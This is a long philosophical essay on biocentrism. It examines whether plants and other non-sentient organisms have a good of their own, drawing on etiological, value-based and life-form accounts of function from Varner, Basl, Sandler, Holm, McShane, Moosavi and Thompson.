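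On another rival account, Robert Cummins's, a part has a function relative to whatever larger system someone is trying to understand. McShane objects that, relative to the economy, a tree's xylem, the tissue that carries water up from the roots, would then have the function of making woodworkers rich. It is hard to see how performing that function could be good for the tree.

Wright's conditions count too many effects as functions. Boorse imagined a scientist whose laser draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. The hose breaks, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is surely not its function. Basl and Sandler answer that an effect gives a thing an end only if it explains why the thing exists in the first place, whereas the gas explains only why the break persists.

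The same answer works for an example that Moosavi takes from Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* A stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays because it creates the backwash, but the backwash did not bring it to the rock. (Moosavi points out that the stick is also awkward for the organisational account, which likewise relies on things persisting because of what they do.)

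### From functions to a good

Varner built his 1998 theory of interests on this account of function. He holds that an organism that feels nothing has a biological interest in something if and only if that thing helps to fulfil one of the organism's biological functions. A part's effect is a biological function if the organism has the part because that effect was adaptive for its ancestors. For example, an oak has leaves because leaves that captured sunlight helped earlier oaks survive and reproduce. Capturing sunlight is therefore a function of the leaves, and the oak has an interest in the sunlight they need to do it. A can opener has no ancestors in this sense, so it has no biological functions or interests.

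Biocentrists needed an account of an organism's ends that met two conditions, and Basl explains in *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* that they found natural selection so attractive because it seems to meet both. First, the ends had to be objective, not dependent on what people happen to care about or imagine wanting if they were plants. Second, the ends couldn't reduce to those of some other being, because any duty to a maple would then really be a duty to whoever benefits from the maple.

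In his 2019 book, which Moosavi quotes, Basl defined ends directly, without using functions. On his account, something is good for an organism that feels nothing if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends. An organism has an end if and only if there was selection for that end among the individual organisms in the population the organism descends from. Selection among whole organisms is supposed to explain why an oak as a whole has ends, and not just its roots and leaves.

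Unlike Varner, Basl thinks that deliberate selection, like natural selection, can give a thing ends, and with them a good of its own. To deny that a can opener has a good of its own, Varner needs a reason to treat the two kinds of selection differently.

### Why natural selection and not design?

Dunnington reports an objection to Varner's restriction, one that even an atheist can appreciate. People usually think a thing's purpose is clearer when someone had it in mind. If deliberate selection could not give a thing ends, organisms that God had designed for certain purposes would have no ends. The objection shows that designed things can have ends, but Varner could accept that and still deny that such ends make anything good *for* the thing that has them.

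He might defend this by pointing out that natural selection tends to preserve parts that helped the organisms that had them, whereas a car designer chooses parts that help drivers. So the ends an oak gets from natural selection are likely to be good for the oak, but those a car gets from its designer need not be good for the car.

This is probably the best reason for preferring natural selection, but it makes history only a guide to what benefits an organism. If we could see that an oak's roots were keeping it alive, we wouldn't need to ask what roots did for its ancestors. This reason also assumes that surviving is good for an oak, which is part of what Varner wanted his theory to explain. And history is an unreliable guide, since natural selection can favour reproduction at the parent's expense.

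The line between natural and deliberate selection is also less sharp than Varner's argument requires. Farmers weeding rice fields pulled up the barnyard grass that stood out, and over time the grass came to look like rice. They weeded deliberately, but they weren't trying to breed a weed that was hard to spot. Toolmakers may also copy designs that have lasted without knowing why they work. Basl notes that if cultural selection shaped artifacts in this way, they might result from the same sorts of process as organisms.

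Other environmental philosophers think evolutionary origin matters in its own right. Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, admits that the usual contrast between nature and human intention is too crude. A thatched hut is as much a product of intention as a motorway, and a restored wetland may involve more planning than a car park. He proposes to look instead at whether an organism is causally connected to the long history of evolution. Breeders and even genetic engineers modify genomes that came from that history, whereas synthetic biologists hope to assemble new genomes from standard pieces of DNA. Preston thinks environmentalists who value the evolutionary process may want to draw the line at synthetic biology.

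Preston's argument concerns the value of organisms, but a thing can be valuable because of its history without having a good of its own. He quotes Holmes Rolston's description of wild places as a historical museum, and the age and origin of museum pieces do give us reason to protect them. A medieval chair may deserve more care than a perfect replica, but nobody concludes that woodworm is bad for the old chair in its own right and not for the replica. Sandler (2012), in *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?*, asks a similar question about the value of living artifacts. Even if being an artifact lowered an organism's value, we would still have to ask whether things could go well or badly for it.

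### Selection among crystals

Natural selection can occur without life, wherever things vary, pass on their variations, and leave more or fewer copies because of them. Moosavi reports Bedau's argument that clay crystals can meet these conditions. Roughly, a growing crystal can repeat an irregularity in its structure from layer to layer, and if it breaks, the pieces can seed new crystals with the same irregularity. An irregularity that made crystals break more easily might therefore become common. Yet hardly anyone would say that such a crystal breaks *in order to* spread, or that it would be worse off if it stayed whole.

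Varner's and Basl's definitions exclude crystals only because they mention organisms. Varner's refers to what was adaptive for an organism's ancestors, and Basl's to selection among individual organisms. If the word "organism" were removed, crystals would seem to qualify. Under these definitions, a crystal can have the right kind of history and still lack ends because it isn't alive, so we still need to explain why life matters.

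Basl could accept that crystals have ends, as he accepts that can openers do, and Moosavi sees no reason why Basl's account should treat other things with a selection history differently. But accepting that crystals have ends would weaken one of Basl's objections to Holm. In his 2012 reply, Basl preferred the etiological account partly because Holm's theory would give interests to hurricanes, and so require us to concede much more. If natural selection can give ends to clay, the etiological account requires a similar concession.

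Groups also pose a problem for biocentrists who rely on natural selection. Basl argues in his paper on the trilemma that these biocentrists have to assume that selection acts only on individual organisms, and that none of the main theories of selection justifies this assumption. According to Dunnington, Basl thinks selection does act on some groups of organisms, though rarely on species and never on ecosystems. An odd assortment of groups would then have goods of their own, as individual organisms do.

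### The Venter cell and Arto

If natural selection is *necessary* for having a good, organisms that people build from scratch have no good of their own. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute came close to building such an organism. They synthesised the genome of a bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, and put it into a living cell in place of the cell's own genome. The cell survived and multiplied under the control of the new genome.

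Holm doubts that this was a radical break with evolution. Apart from a few "watermarks" the team had added, the genome was a copy of one that had evolved. The rest of the original cell, including the parts that ran its metabolism, had evolved too. So on Varner's definition the Venter cell probably had interests, provided that bacteria can count as its ancestors even though a machine copied the genome.

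Biologists have since moved further away from copying. In 2016 the same institute produced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism known to grow independently in the laboratory. In 2019 a team in Cambridge replaced the whole genome of *E. coli*, about four million letters long, with a synthetic one that used a simplified version of the genetic code. Researchers at Indiana University let a minimal cell based on the Venter Institute's work evolve for about 2,000 generations, and reported in 2023 that it had regained the fitness it lost when its genome was cut down. But each project began with cells and genes that had evolved, so none of them is a clean test of Varner's view.

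Holm imagines an organism called Arto. Some chemists are trying to make simple cells, known as protocells, entirely from non-living materials, and Arto is what they might produce if they succeeded. It has a membrane, a metabolism and a genome, and it grows and reproduces in a dish. Its makers have not programmed it to do any particular job. The membrane lets in only certain molecules, which the metabolism uses partly to maintain the membrane. Then something damages the membrane so badly that it stops filtering, and Arto begins to die.

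If this would be bad for a yeast cell, it seems just as bad for Arto. But on Varner's definition nothing has gone wrong, because Arto has no ancestors, and so its membrane never had a function. Varner accepted that his theory left some possible organisms without interests, and that his case for biocentrism was therefore incomplete.

The consequence becomes stranger if Arto reproduces before it dies, because natural selection can begin to give its descendants functions and interests once they vary in ways that affect their survival. Holm notes that if the right variations never arise, the descendants will never acquire them. Whether a torn membrane is bad for one of these cells could therefore depend on whether its relatives happened to differ from one another several generations earlier.

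Basl thinks this is a reason to give up Varner's restriction, not the etiological account. Arto's membrane is there because its designers wanted it to filter molecules, so filtering is its function, and damage to it is bad for Arto. This gives the answer Holm wanted, but the reasoning applies equally to a coffee filter, and it makes Arto's good depend on what its designers had in mind. If the same molecules had come together through a laboratory accident, the resulting cell would have had no ends.

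### An exact copy with no history

Basl and Sandler discuss accidents of this kind with the help of two principles about things that are *intrinsically identical*, meaning that they have the same internal properties, behaviour and dispositions:

- *Weak equivalence*: if two things are intrinsically identical, either both have a good of their own or neither does.
- *Strong equivalence*: in addition, the same things are good and bad for both of them.

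The etiological account conflicts with both strong and weak equivalence. Engineers might build an organism that matched an evolved one in every detail but choose its parts for different reasons. The two would then have different ends, so different things would be good for them, contrary to strong equivalence. The conflict with weak equivalence arises if chance produces a duplicate of an evolved flower. The evolved flower makes nectar in order to attract pollinators, but the duplicate's nectar has no purpose, so on this account only the evolved flower has a good of its own.

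Basl and Sandler admit that the two principles are intuitive. They reject them for the following reason:

1. It is plausible that organisms such as maples have a good of their own.
2. The etiological account is the best available explanation of how they can have one.
3. The etiological account is incompatible with both principles.
4. So it is plausible that both principles are false.

Much depends on how good the alternatives to the etiological theory are. Holm defines an interest as whatever contributes to self-maintenance, which gives the duplicate the same interests as the flower. Anyone who thinks his theory is at least as good as the etiological one can hold that the maple has a good of its own without giving up either principle. Holm's theory has problems too, such as implying that flames have interests, but that is not obviously harder to accept than the etiological theory's implication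 that can openers have them. If the best available theory implies that watering benefits only one of two indistinguishable flowers, we have a reason to keep looking for a better one.

In his reply to Holm, Basl tries to make the result easier to accept by arguing that a chance duplicate of a dog would still have a mind, so torturing it would still be bad for it. This removes the most repellent consequence, but it doesn't help with the flower, which has no mind. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, who argued that if winged lions suddenly came into existence, we couldn't determine the function of their wings without knowing something about their selection history. In Basl's own example, he is looking for a tool in a box of gears and throws some parts over his shoulder, which happen to land in the arrangement of a clock. He thinks this object doesn't have the end of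 telling the time, so failing to wind it doesn't frustrate any end.

He may well be right about the wings and the clock, but these examples are about what things are *for*. We can be unsure what a flower's purple spots are for, or whether they are for anything, and still think that weedkiller is bad for the flower. The clock is an especially poor guide because most people already believe that ordinary clocks have no good of their own, so they would expect an accidental clock to have none either.

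History sometimes makes a difference between perfect copies. A forged banknote is not money, even if no test can distinguish it from a real one. But being money depends on who issued the note, which is a fact about people and institutions. Whether a flower is doing well seems to depend much more on its condition and surroundings.

### When old ends do harm

McShane objects to the etiological account with the example of a naturally evolved plant. She imagines that it evolved in a warm, moist climate, where the pores in its leaves let out a great deal of water. This kept its ancestors cool, and they were in little danger of drying out. Then the climate becomes cool and dry. Natural selection shaped the pores to release water quickly, but doing so may now kill the plant. If promoting a plant's ends is always good for it, the etiological account implies that losing water quickly is good for this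 plant. McShane calls the view behind this result "deeply conservative", because it treats whatever worked in the past as best for the future.

Basl replies that ends can be *nested*. We can describe the pores' end as losing water quickly, losing it at a rate that suits the climate, or helping the plant survive and reproduce. All three descriptions are correct, and he leaves open which should take priority. McShane thinks a theory of welfare has to put survival and reproduction first and count the narrower ends only when they serve these. The pores' rapid loss of water would then no longer count as good for the plant.

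She believes that this version still fails, because it can't allow anything new to be good for a plant. Suppose a mutation saves a plant's life by making its pores close earlier in the day. No ancestor's pores closed early, so natural selection did not favour closing early. But this objection to Basl seems too quick. On his definition, something is good for an organism if it promotes one of the organism's ends, even if it is not itself an end. Survival is an old end, and closing early promotes it. Nested ends therefore give Basl a reasonable answer about the plant, but they also mean that particular functions no longer matter much and nearly everything depends on survival and reproduction.

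The answer does not help with McShane's other example, in which she designs a car with a button whose purpose is to make the car explode. On Basl's view, exploding should therefore be good for the car, even though it is bad for a car if anything is. The car has no broader end of survival, because it has only the ends its designer gave it, and she wanted it to explode. The problem remains if something more like natural selection replaces her intentions. If manufacturers copied the button because exploding cars had become popular, exploding still wouldn't benefit the cars.

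Basl might dismiss this, since few people have firm views about the welfare of cars, but some bacteria are harder to dismiss. Engineers have built "kill switches" into them so that they will die if they escape from the laboratory. The switch is there because it kills the bacterium, so on Basl's view dying after an escape seems to be one of the bacterium's ends. He could say that this end conflicts with others, such as survival, and that survival matters more, but he would still have to say that dying is good for the bacterium in one respect. It would be more natural to say that its death is good for the people outside and, if anything can be bad for a bacterium, simply bad for the bacterium.

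### Borrowed goals

Taylor held that a machine's goals are "derivative" and a living thing's are "original", and that only original goals give a thing a good of its own. This seems to explain what has gone wrong in the cases above, since the explosion serves the designer's purposes and the kill switch serves the engineers'. As Moosavi notes, critics complain that Taylor did not make clear what "derivative" means. A *derivative end* is one that something has only because of its relation to the ends of something else, but he could have had several relations in mind. Basl and Sandler consider two of them.

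One way an artifact's ends depend on something else is that we have to look outside the artifact to explain them. To explain why a clock's gears are there to keep time, we have to mention the clockmaker's intentions. Basl and Sandler reply that the same is true of organisms. Poison ivy makes a toxin that protects it, and to explain why the toxin has this end, we have to mention the animals that would otherwise have eaten the plant.

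Taylor could answer that hungry animals are not designers, and that what matters is whether the explanation involves someone's *intentions*. In reply, Basl and Sandler imagine parents who use genes and upbringing to steer their child towards a career in music. The child grows up with a strong desire to be a musician and works towards it. Her parents' intentions help to explain why she has this goal, but the goal is still hers. Basl and Sandler conclude that why a goal exists and whose goal it is are separate questions. The barnyard grass supports their conclusion. Farmers' intentions help to explain why it looks like rice, but the resemblance benefits the grass, not the farmers.

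This is a good argument against the claim that a thing cannot have ends of its own if someone else's intentions explain them, but it does not show that a car's ends are its own. The musician's goal is presumably hers because she wants to achieve it. Neither a car nor a bacterium wants anything, so Basl and Sandler need another reason for saying that a synthetic bacterium's ends belong to it. They think it is enough that the bacterium is organised towards those ends. But this is the sufficiency thesis again, and the musician's story gives a biocentrist who doubts that the thesis applies to cars no new reason to accept that it does.

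### Created for use

The other relation is creation for use. People make cars and coffee mugs to serve their own ends, but nobody made the wild oak for anything. Organisms use one another, and some, such as clownfish and sea anemones, evolved together to their mutual benefit. But neither species created the other to use it. So perhaps a thing has no good of its own if someone created it to be used.

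Basl and Sandler answer with the examples of dogs and blueberries. People bred some dogs to catch rats and others to herd sheep, but breaking a sheepdog's leg is plainly bad for the dog, besides making it less useful. A follower of Singer will say this is because dogs feel pain, so blueberries are a better test. Growers have bred blueberry bushes to produce more and tastier fruit. In alkaline soil, these bushes grow more slowly, are less hardy and are more prone to pests and disease. Anyone who thinks such soil is bad for a wild bush will find it hard to deny that it is bad for a cultivated one.

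A biocentrist could point out that breeders altered a plant that already had roots and leaves, which had evolved without them, and perhaps the blueberry's good comes from this older part of its history. Basl and Sandler reply that it would make no difference if people had created the organism from scratch. Its makers' plans would explain how it came to exist, but its good would depend on how it is organised. Biocentrists who think that a torn membrane is bad for Arto have reason to agree, since Arto has no older history from which its good could come. It would be odd if the damage stopped being bad for Arto because its makers had intended to sell it.

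A biocentrist may be tempted to say that creation for use deprives coffee mugs of a good but not living things. Basl and Sandler object that this gives up the explanation it was meant to defend:

1. The biocentrist says that a mug has no good of its own because people created it for use.
2. People also created cultivated blueberries for use, or at least shaped them for it, and she agrees that these have a good of their own.
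3. So creation for use isn't enough to deprive a thing of a good.
4. She adds that it is enough only if the thing is not alive.
5. But what now separates the mug from the blueberry bush is that the bush is alive, and she has not explained why that matters.

The objection succeeds against someone who simply makes an exception for living things. But one can still reply that a blueberry bush has further ends, such as growing, that don't consist in being useful to anyone, while a mug has no such further ends. Moosavi develops a third reading of "derivative" along these lines, on which whether a thing's ends are derivative depends on what makes them count as ends at all, rather than on who caused the thing to have them.

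### What do the words "of its own" require?

McShane questions Taylor's contrast at a more basic level. She asks what condition is imposed by the words "of its own", which biocentrists introduced to exclude artifacts, and why a thing should have to meet that condition to be harmed.

Having "a good of its own" can't mean that an entity's good is independent of how others fare, because many living things depend on one another. It can't mean that nobody else shares the good, since two people can have an interest in the same thing. It also can't mean that the entity came by its good without outside help, because every organism had ancestors and nobody creates her own interests.

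McShane thinks we are left with a kind of *isolation test*, in which we ask whether anything would still be good for the entity if everything else were gone, including all other interests and preferences. The oak is supposed to pass and the car to fail, since a working oil pump is good for the car only in the sense that it is good for people who want to drive.

She doubts that even this test is fair to organisms that depend closely on others. If we take away the interests of the bacteria around trees' roots, soils that harm the trees only by harming the bacteria seem to stop being bad for the trees. But the trees need the bacteria only for nitrogen, and could do without them if a gardener supplied it as fertiliser. The bacteria are a means to something good for the tree, whereas the driver is supposed to be the reason anything counts as good for the car. So this example probably doesn't show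 that the test is unfair.

There is also a reason to require that an entity have a good of its own. McShane wonders whether the requirement reflects a Western preference for self-sufficiency, but she also connects it with the idea that individuals matter separately. A dog's interests are not just part of the interests of its owner, its species or the place where it lives, so we can't discount harm to the dog merely because those others are doing well. Without the requirement, we might lose the reason for considering each individual by itself.

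The result of the isolation test depends on what we imagine taking away. If people died out tomorrow, their cars would still have been designed for driving. On the etiological account, the cars would keep their ends, so rust would still be bad for them, as Basl and Sandler believe. If we imagine instead that people had never existed, there would be no cars, except perhaps one that formed by accident. Basl would have to say that this car had no ends, as he says of the accidental clock, but he would have to say the same of an accidental copy of Arto. Holm would say that things could be good or bad for the copy of Arto but not for the car, because only the copy would maintain itself. We therefore need a theory of what makes something good for a thing before we can tell what passes the test.

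## Can life be relevant without being explained by some other feature?

Feedback, self-maintenance and a history of selection are all facts about how a thing works or how it came to exist, and we can always ask why such facts should make anything good for the thing. Moosavi thinks this question was bound to arise, because neither the etiological nor the organisational account mentions value. She proposes to start instead from what we already accept when we say that an oak's roots have a function. Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson start from the idea that describing something as alive already involves a standard for how well it is doing. Neither proposal derives the oak's good from some more basic fact, so a critic may suspect Moosavi, Foot and Thompson of simply refusing to answer Basl and Sandler's question.

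### Functions that presuppose a beneficiary

Moosavi relies on the *value-based* view of functions, which Mark Bedau and Peter McLaughlin have defended. On this view, calling something a function presupposes a beneficiary, someone or something that benefits when the function succeeds. The word "gift" works in much the same way. Wrapping a book doesn't create a recipient, but if the book is a gift, it must be for someone. Similarly, roots don't create the oak's good by taking up water, but if taking up water is their function, something must benefit from it. Functions are therefore evidence that a being with a good of its own is already there.

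Nguyen defends a similar view by looking at which effects we call functions. If his heart could pump blood just as well in silence, he wouldn't miss its noise, so making the noise is not its function. A weakened immune system regularly fails to stop infections, but nobody thinks that is its function. Even if natural selection favours clay crystals that break easily, they don't break *in order to* spread. The view also seems to explain this, because spreading does the crystals no good.

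A harder case is a man whose torturers will never let him go. Living may no longer be good for him, yet his heart still has the function of pumping blood. Nguyen replies that a function only has to do some good, which other things can outweigh. He says the same about animals that mate once and die. Their adrenal glands release hormones that help the animals sustain the effort of mating but also kill them. He counts reproducing as a good for the animal, so the glands still do it some good. These replies save the view but make it hard to test, because with a broad enough list of goods, we could find a benefit in almost any effect that biologists call a function.

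Larry Wright, whose 1973 analysis started the etiological tradition, had adopted a value-based view by 2013, but most philosophers of biology have not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes fairly broad agreement that distinguishing a trait's function from its accidental benefits requires some appeal to past selection. Moosavi admits that the value-based view is controversial, and that many philosophers now think biologists use "function" in several senses. She aims to show that biocentrists can't derive interests from functions without the value-based view, rather than to prove the view itself.

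### Who benefits from an oak's roots

Her argument, slightly reworded, has four premises:

1. Living organisms are goal-directed, functionally organised systems.
2. Calling something a function presupposes a being with a good of its own, which benefits when the function succeeds.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the ends or interests of anyone outside it.
4. The beneficiary of these functions therefore can't be outside the organism, so it must be the organism itself.
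5. Therefore all living organisms have a good of their own.

Premise 2 leaves open who the beneficiary is. Moosavi identifies the beneficiary using a more exact version of Taylor's idea of a derivative end. On this version, an end is derivative if it counts as an end only because it serves the ends of something else. Taking up water counts as an end of the roots because it serves the oak's ends of surviving and growing, but surviving counts as an end of the oak whether or not it serves anything else. This explains why water benefits the oak and not its roots.

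A car's ends are derivative in the same way. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but its function is to carry people because that is what people find useful. No single person decides this, so a driver who uses his car to frighten cyclists doesn't make that its function. But Moosavi thinks that if a car somehow came into existence in a world without people, it would have no functions. It might be able to move, but it would not be *supposed* to move, so a flat tyre would not be a failure.

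Basl and Sandler took "derivative" to be about human intentions or creation for use. Moosavi is asking about *constitutive* dependence, which concerns what makes something an end. A carpenter causes a chess king to exist, but the piece is a king only because of the rules of chess. Parents may have caused their daughter's ambition to be a musician in roughly the same way, but it doesn't follow that her ambition is an ambition only because of what they want.

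Moosavi's example of an organism that people have shaped for use is the Merino sheep, which farmers bred for its long wool. Producing wool for textiles is an end of the sheep only because people want textiles. But the sheep also has the ends of staying alive, developing and reproducing, and its legs and heart have functions that don't depend on anyone's wanting wool. The same distinction applies to the bacteria with kill switches. On her view, the switch serves the engineers and the other parts serve the bacterium, so we don't have to say that dying after an escape is good for the bacterium.

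One might object that a synthetic bacterium's survival is derivative too, if its makers wanted it to survive so that it would keep making a drug. An example from Nguyen helps answer this. Alice is an expert at building simple cells from molecules. After a blow to the head, she believes that the part of a cell that runs its metabolism stores its genetic information, and vice versa. She still remembers how to put a cell together, and she builds one, called Steve, that works perfectly. Nobody intended Steve's metabolising part to metabolise, and natural selection didn't shape it. But without that part Steve would die, and it is natural to say that the part's function is to metabolise.

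We can try the same test on a car. Suppose a mechanic with a similar head injury mistakes the oil pump for the fuel pump, but still puts every part in the right place. We would naturally say that the oil pump's function is to move oil, whatever he believed. So the example of Steve doesn't by itself show that organisms are special. But Moosavi can explain the car's case, because moving oil helps the car carry people, which is what people in general want from cars. To explain Steve's case, we don't seem to need anyone to want anything from him.

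### What is an oak for?

In *Organisms*, Nicholson (2013) points out a difference that seems to support this. We can ask what a car, its oil pump, or an oak's roots are for, but it is odd to ask what the oak itself is for. He concludes that whole machines have functions and whole organisms normally don't, because a thing has a function only if its operation is good for something else. Domesticated organisms are exceptions. A sheepdog's function is to herd sheep, but only because a farmer has put the dog's own activity to use.

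He illustrates the difference with a comparison from McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner circulates fluid because this helps the machine perform, and the machine's performance is good for its owner. So if we keep asking who benefits, we end with the elephant in the first case and with a person, rather than the machine, in the second.

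This is suggestive, but the fact that an oak isn't for anything doesn't show that anything is good for the oak. A glacier isn't for anything either, and nobody infers that it has a good of its own. Moosavi also needs the claim that an oak's parts have functions, which implies that something benefits from them. Since the oak isn't itself for anything, we have no reason to look for a beneficiary beyond the oak. A glacier has no parts with functions, so the question of what benefits from them doesn't arise.

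Nicholson doesn't fully agree with her, however. He accepts an organisational account of functions, which she thinks cannot support claims about interests. He also says that the *immediate* beneficiary of the air conditioner's pump is the air conditioner. If machines can be beneficiaries in this sense, being a beneficiary doesn't require having a good of one's own. She would presumably reply that the pump benefits the air conditioner only in the sense of making it work better. But Singer says the same about watering a tree, so she needs a reason to take "benefit" more seriously for an oak than for an air conditioner.

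### Is the argument circular?

The argument concludes that organisms have a good of their own from a view of functions that already involves such a good. Moosavi concedes that the objection of circularity is "not entirely off base". But she points out that the value-based view has independent support in the philosophy of biology. People who deny that trees have interests usually do so because trees can't feel, not because of a theory of functions. And premise 2 is only that *something* benefits from a function, so she has to argue separately that the oak does.

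This clears Nguyen of begging the question in the usual sense, but it is less certain that she can persuade a follower of Singer. She introduces the idea of what is good for a living thing with examples that include sunlight for a plant and oxygen for a bacterium, and a sentientist would reject both. If the examples include only creatures that feel, a sentientist may agree that a heart's function presupposes a beneficiary and still doubt that roots have functions in the same sense.

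She can then avoid the conclusion in two ways. She can reject premise 2 and say that when botanists call taking up water a function of roots, they mean only that roots exist because earlier roots took up water. Or she can accept premise 2 and reject premise 1. If functions need a beneficiary, and nothing is good for an oak, then its roots take up water without having the function of doing so. That is an odd claim, but it may not seem much odder to her than her existing claim that drought isn't bad for oaks.

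Moosavi acknowledges that her argument depends on whether the value-based view is correct, and that we can't use the argument to work out independently which things have interests, or what those interests are. People who already regard an oak as functionally organised, in the sense that involves value, can use it to see what else they are committed to.

Basl and Sandler would find this unsatisfying, because they hold that claims about what is good for a plant are arbitrary unless something explains, or grounds, the plant's having a good. Nguyen answers that someone who understands functions in terms of what is good for organisms can think that something grounds an organism's having a good without yet knowing what. People could tell water from other liquids long before they knew its chemistry. He also quotes Bedau's suggestion that biologists can discover by ordinary investigation what makes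 a plant healthier. This is a fair reply to the charge that such claims are arbitrary. But Basl and Sandler also wanted to know why an oak has a good when other organised things do not, and the possibility of a later explanation doesn't answer that question.

### Must the beneficiary be the oak?

In premise 4, Moosavi concludes by elimination that the oak is the beneficiary. If nothing outside the organism is the beneficiary, the organism itself must be. But some things inside an organism are not the organism, and the line between inside and outside isn't always where her argument needs it to be.

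An oak, for example, spends a great deal of energy on acorns, and producing seeds killed McShane's drought-stricken plant. If producing seeds must benefit something, the seedling is the obvious candidate. Nguyen would say that reproducing is good for the parent as well, but the value-based view doesn't require this. Moosavi doesn't need reproduction to benefit the parent, because premise 3 is only about *some* functions. Roots that bring water to an oak appear to serve that oak, even if its acorns don't.

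Genes are a harder case. According to Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, William FitzPatrick draws on Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* to question whether an organism's evolved functions serve its flourishing. Perhaps an oak's roots and acorns both exist to get its genes copied. The beneficiary would then be the genes inside the oak rather than the oak itself, and premise 4 would be false. Most people would rule out genes because they think it absurd that anything could be good for a gene, but this relies on a prior conviction that oaks can benefit and genes can't. A sentientist who also rules out the oak, and concludes that the roots have no beneficiary, is reasoning in the same way.

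### A machine with no users

Suppose the robot that mines ore and makes its own spare parts outlives everyone who had a use for it. Its welding arm still mends its cracks, but no one outside the robot benefits. By the reasoning of premises 3 and 4, the robot might seem to be its own beneficiary. Moosavi could answer that mending counts as the arm's function only because engineers wanted a mining robot that would last. The arm's function would then still be to serve the people who had a use for the robot, even though they have died.

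We can't give this answer if the robot came together by accident. She says that an accidental car would have no functions, which is easy to believe, because without people there is nothing a car is supposed to do. But if an accidental robot kept itself in repair, we would be tempted to say that its arm is *for* mending, much as we say that bark is for protecting the trunk. Premises 2 to 4 would then imply that the robot has a good of its own. To deny that the arm has this function, we would need a reason for treating bark differently, and Basl and Sandler rejected "the oak is alive" as a reason at the start. Tugby (2020), in *Organic Powers*, reports that the philosopher John Nolt sees no reason why machines could not one day have functions that promote their own survival.

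Being alive therefore matters to the argument only because it determines which things premise 1 is about. The oak differs from the car because the car's functions depend on human ends and the roots' functions don't. For cars, chairs and can openers, this answers Basl and Sandler better than origin or goal-directedness did. It bears directly on who benefits, it isn't another name for life, and it explains why two things can both have functions when only one has a good of its own. But Moosavi doesn't explain why anything is good for an oak at all. She relies on her readers' belief that its roots have functions in the sense that involves value, and she gives readers who don't believe this no reason to do so.

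### Life as a basic category

Other philosophers treat life itself as central to having a good. In 1963, Georg Henrik von Wright held that asking which beings have a good is broadly the same as asking which beings have a life. We say that people, animals and plants thrive or do badly, and he thought such words belong to things that have a life. Robin Attfield argued in 1981 that trees have a good of their own, which consists in developing and exercising the capacities natural to their kind. On a view like this, an oak does well by growing, putting out leaves and producing acorns because that is how oaks live, and we don't need some further feature of oaks to explain why these things are good for them.

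Von Wright's remark is mainly about what it makes sense to say, so a critic could reply that our language merely favours living things. Foot and Thompson offer more of a theory. Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, explains that Foot's main subject was human virtue. Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that justice is good in a human being in much the same way that deep roots are good in an oak. Although we can evaluate almost anything by how it serves us, we evaluate an oak's roots by the part they play in the life of an oak.

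Thompson provided the account of what such a life is. A *life-form*, in his sense, is a kind of living thing with a characteristic way of living. We describe a life-form in what he calls *natural-historical judgements*, the sort of sentence found in a field guide, such as "the bobcat breeds in spring" or "oaks have deep roots". He claims that these sentences have a logic that other general statements lack.

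### "Oaks have deep roots" and "toasters brown bread"

"Oaks have deep roots" implies that an oak with shallow roots has something wrong with it. Few general statements allow this kind of inference. "Minnesota winters are cold," for example, doesn't imply that a mild winter there is defective. The statement about oaks isn't about every oak, since some grow in cracks in a rock. It isn't about most oaks either, since it could still be true if a disease had stunted the roots of most of the oaks now living, just as bobcats would still be four-legged animals if most of them had lost a leg in accidents.

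Thompson's explanation is that natural-historical judgements connect with one another as means and ends. Oaks have deep roots to hold up a heavy trunk, and a heavy trunk to carry their leaves into the light. As Moosavi interprets him, a characteristic belongs to an organism's life-form only if it is both a means to something else in the organism's life and an end that something else serves. She imagines a breed of sheep that grows so much wool that it overheats unless people shear it. Its short summer wool keeps it cool, but nothing else about the sheep is there for the sake of short wool. So "the sheep has short wool in summer" doesn't describe its life-form.

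"Toasters brown bread" seems to have the same logic. It is true even though some toasters are broken and others are never used. A toaster that leaves bread white is defective. The wires get hot in order to brown the bread, and the toaster has a plug in order to heat the wires. If Thompson's account ended here, it would imply that toasters have a life-form.

He distinguishes the two sentences by what must be the case for each to be true. Toasters have wires in order to brown bread only if someone has judged that they do, or has made some related judgement about toasters. Oaks had deep roots in order to hold up their trunks before there was anyone to say so. Biologists often discover life-forms that nobody had recognised, and then find out how they live. An expedition might find an unknown worm on the sea floor, but it won't find a kind of toaster that nobody ever thought of as being for anything.

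This resembles the point about constitutive dependence and has a similar weakness. Suppose robots kept building new kinds of robot after people lost track of them. We might later discover one of these kinds and learn what its parts did for one another, as we would with the worm. If no person had ever made a judgement about that kind, Thompson's condition would exclude it only if the robots that built it had made judgements of their own.

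### Volcanoes and the water cycle

Something can be independent of anyone's judgement without being a life-form. Volcanoes form when magma reaches the surface, and they erupt when pressure builds up. These general truths would hold if nobody had ever thought about volcanoes. The stages depend on one another, and geologists speak of a volcano's life cycle. But a volcano that fails to erupt isn't defective. Moosavi concludes that "in order to" must mean more than "causes". A thing's characteristics must also contribute to something good in its life, and nothing in a volcano's existence is good in that way.

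This gives the right result for volcanoes, but it limits how a biocentrist can use the theory. If we have to know that deep roots do some good in an oak's life before we can apply Thompson's kind of judgement to the oak, we can't use that judgement to show that the oak has a good.

Tugby presents a related dilemma in discussing David Oderberg, who thinks that only organisms act for the sake of their own flourishing. In the water cycle, water evaporates, condenses and falls as rain. Each stage makes the next possible, and the cycle tends to recover after a drought. If "flourish" is defined so that only living things can do it, then the water cycle doesn't flourish, but this explains nothing. If "flourish" means something else, such as keeping a stable process going, it is hard to see why the water cycle isn't flourishing when it runs normally.

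Appealing to the nature of each kind of thing doesn't solve this. E. J. Lowe held that a bee ought to fly because of what bees are, even if it never leaves the hive. Tugby points out that, by the same reasoning, a lump of salt ought to dissolve in water. He thinks it may work better to accept, as a basic fact, that some of what organisms do is valuable for them. This avoids the circle, because we would no longer define flourishing in terms of life. But it doesn't explain why an oak's activity has this value when the water cycle's doesn't. Tugby doesn't commit to the proposal, and he also considers whether the line between organisms and other things might be blurred.

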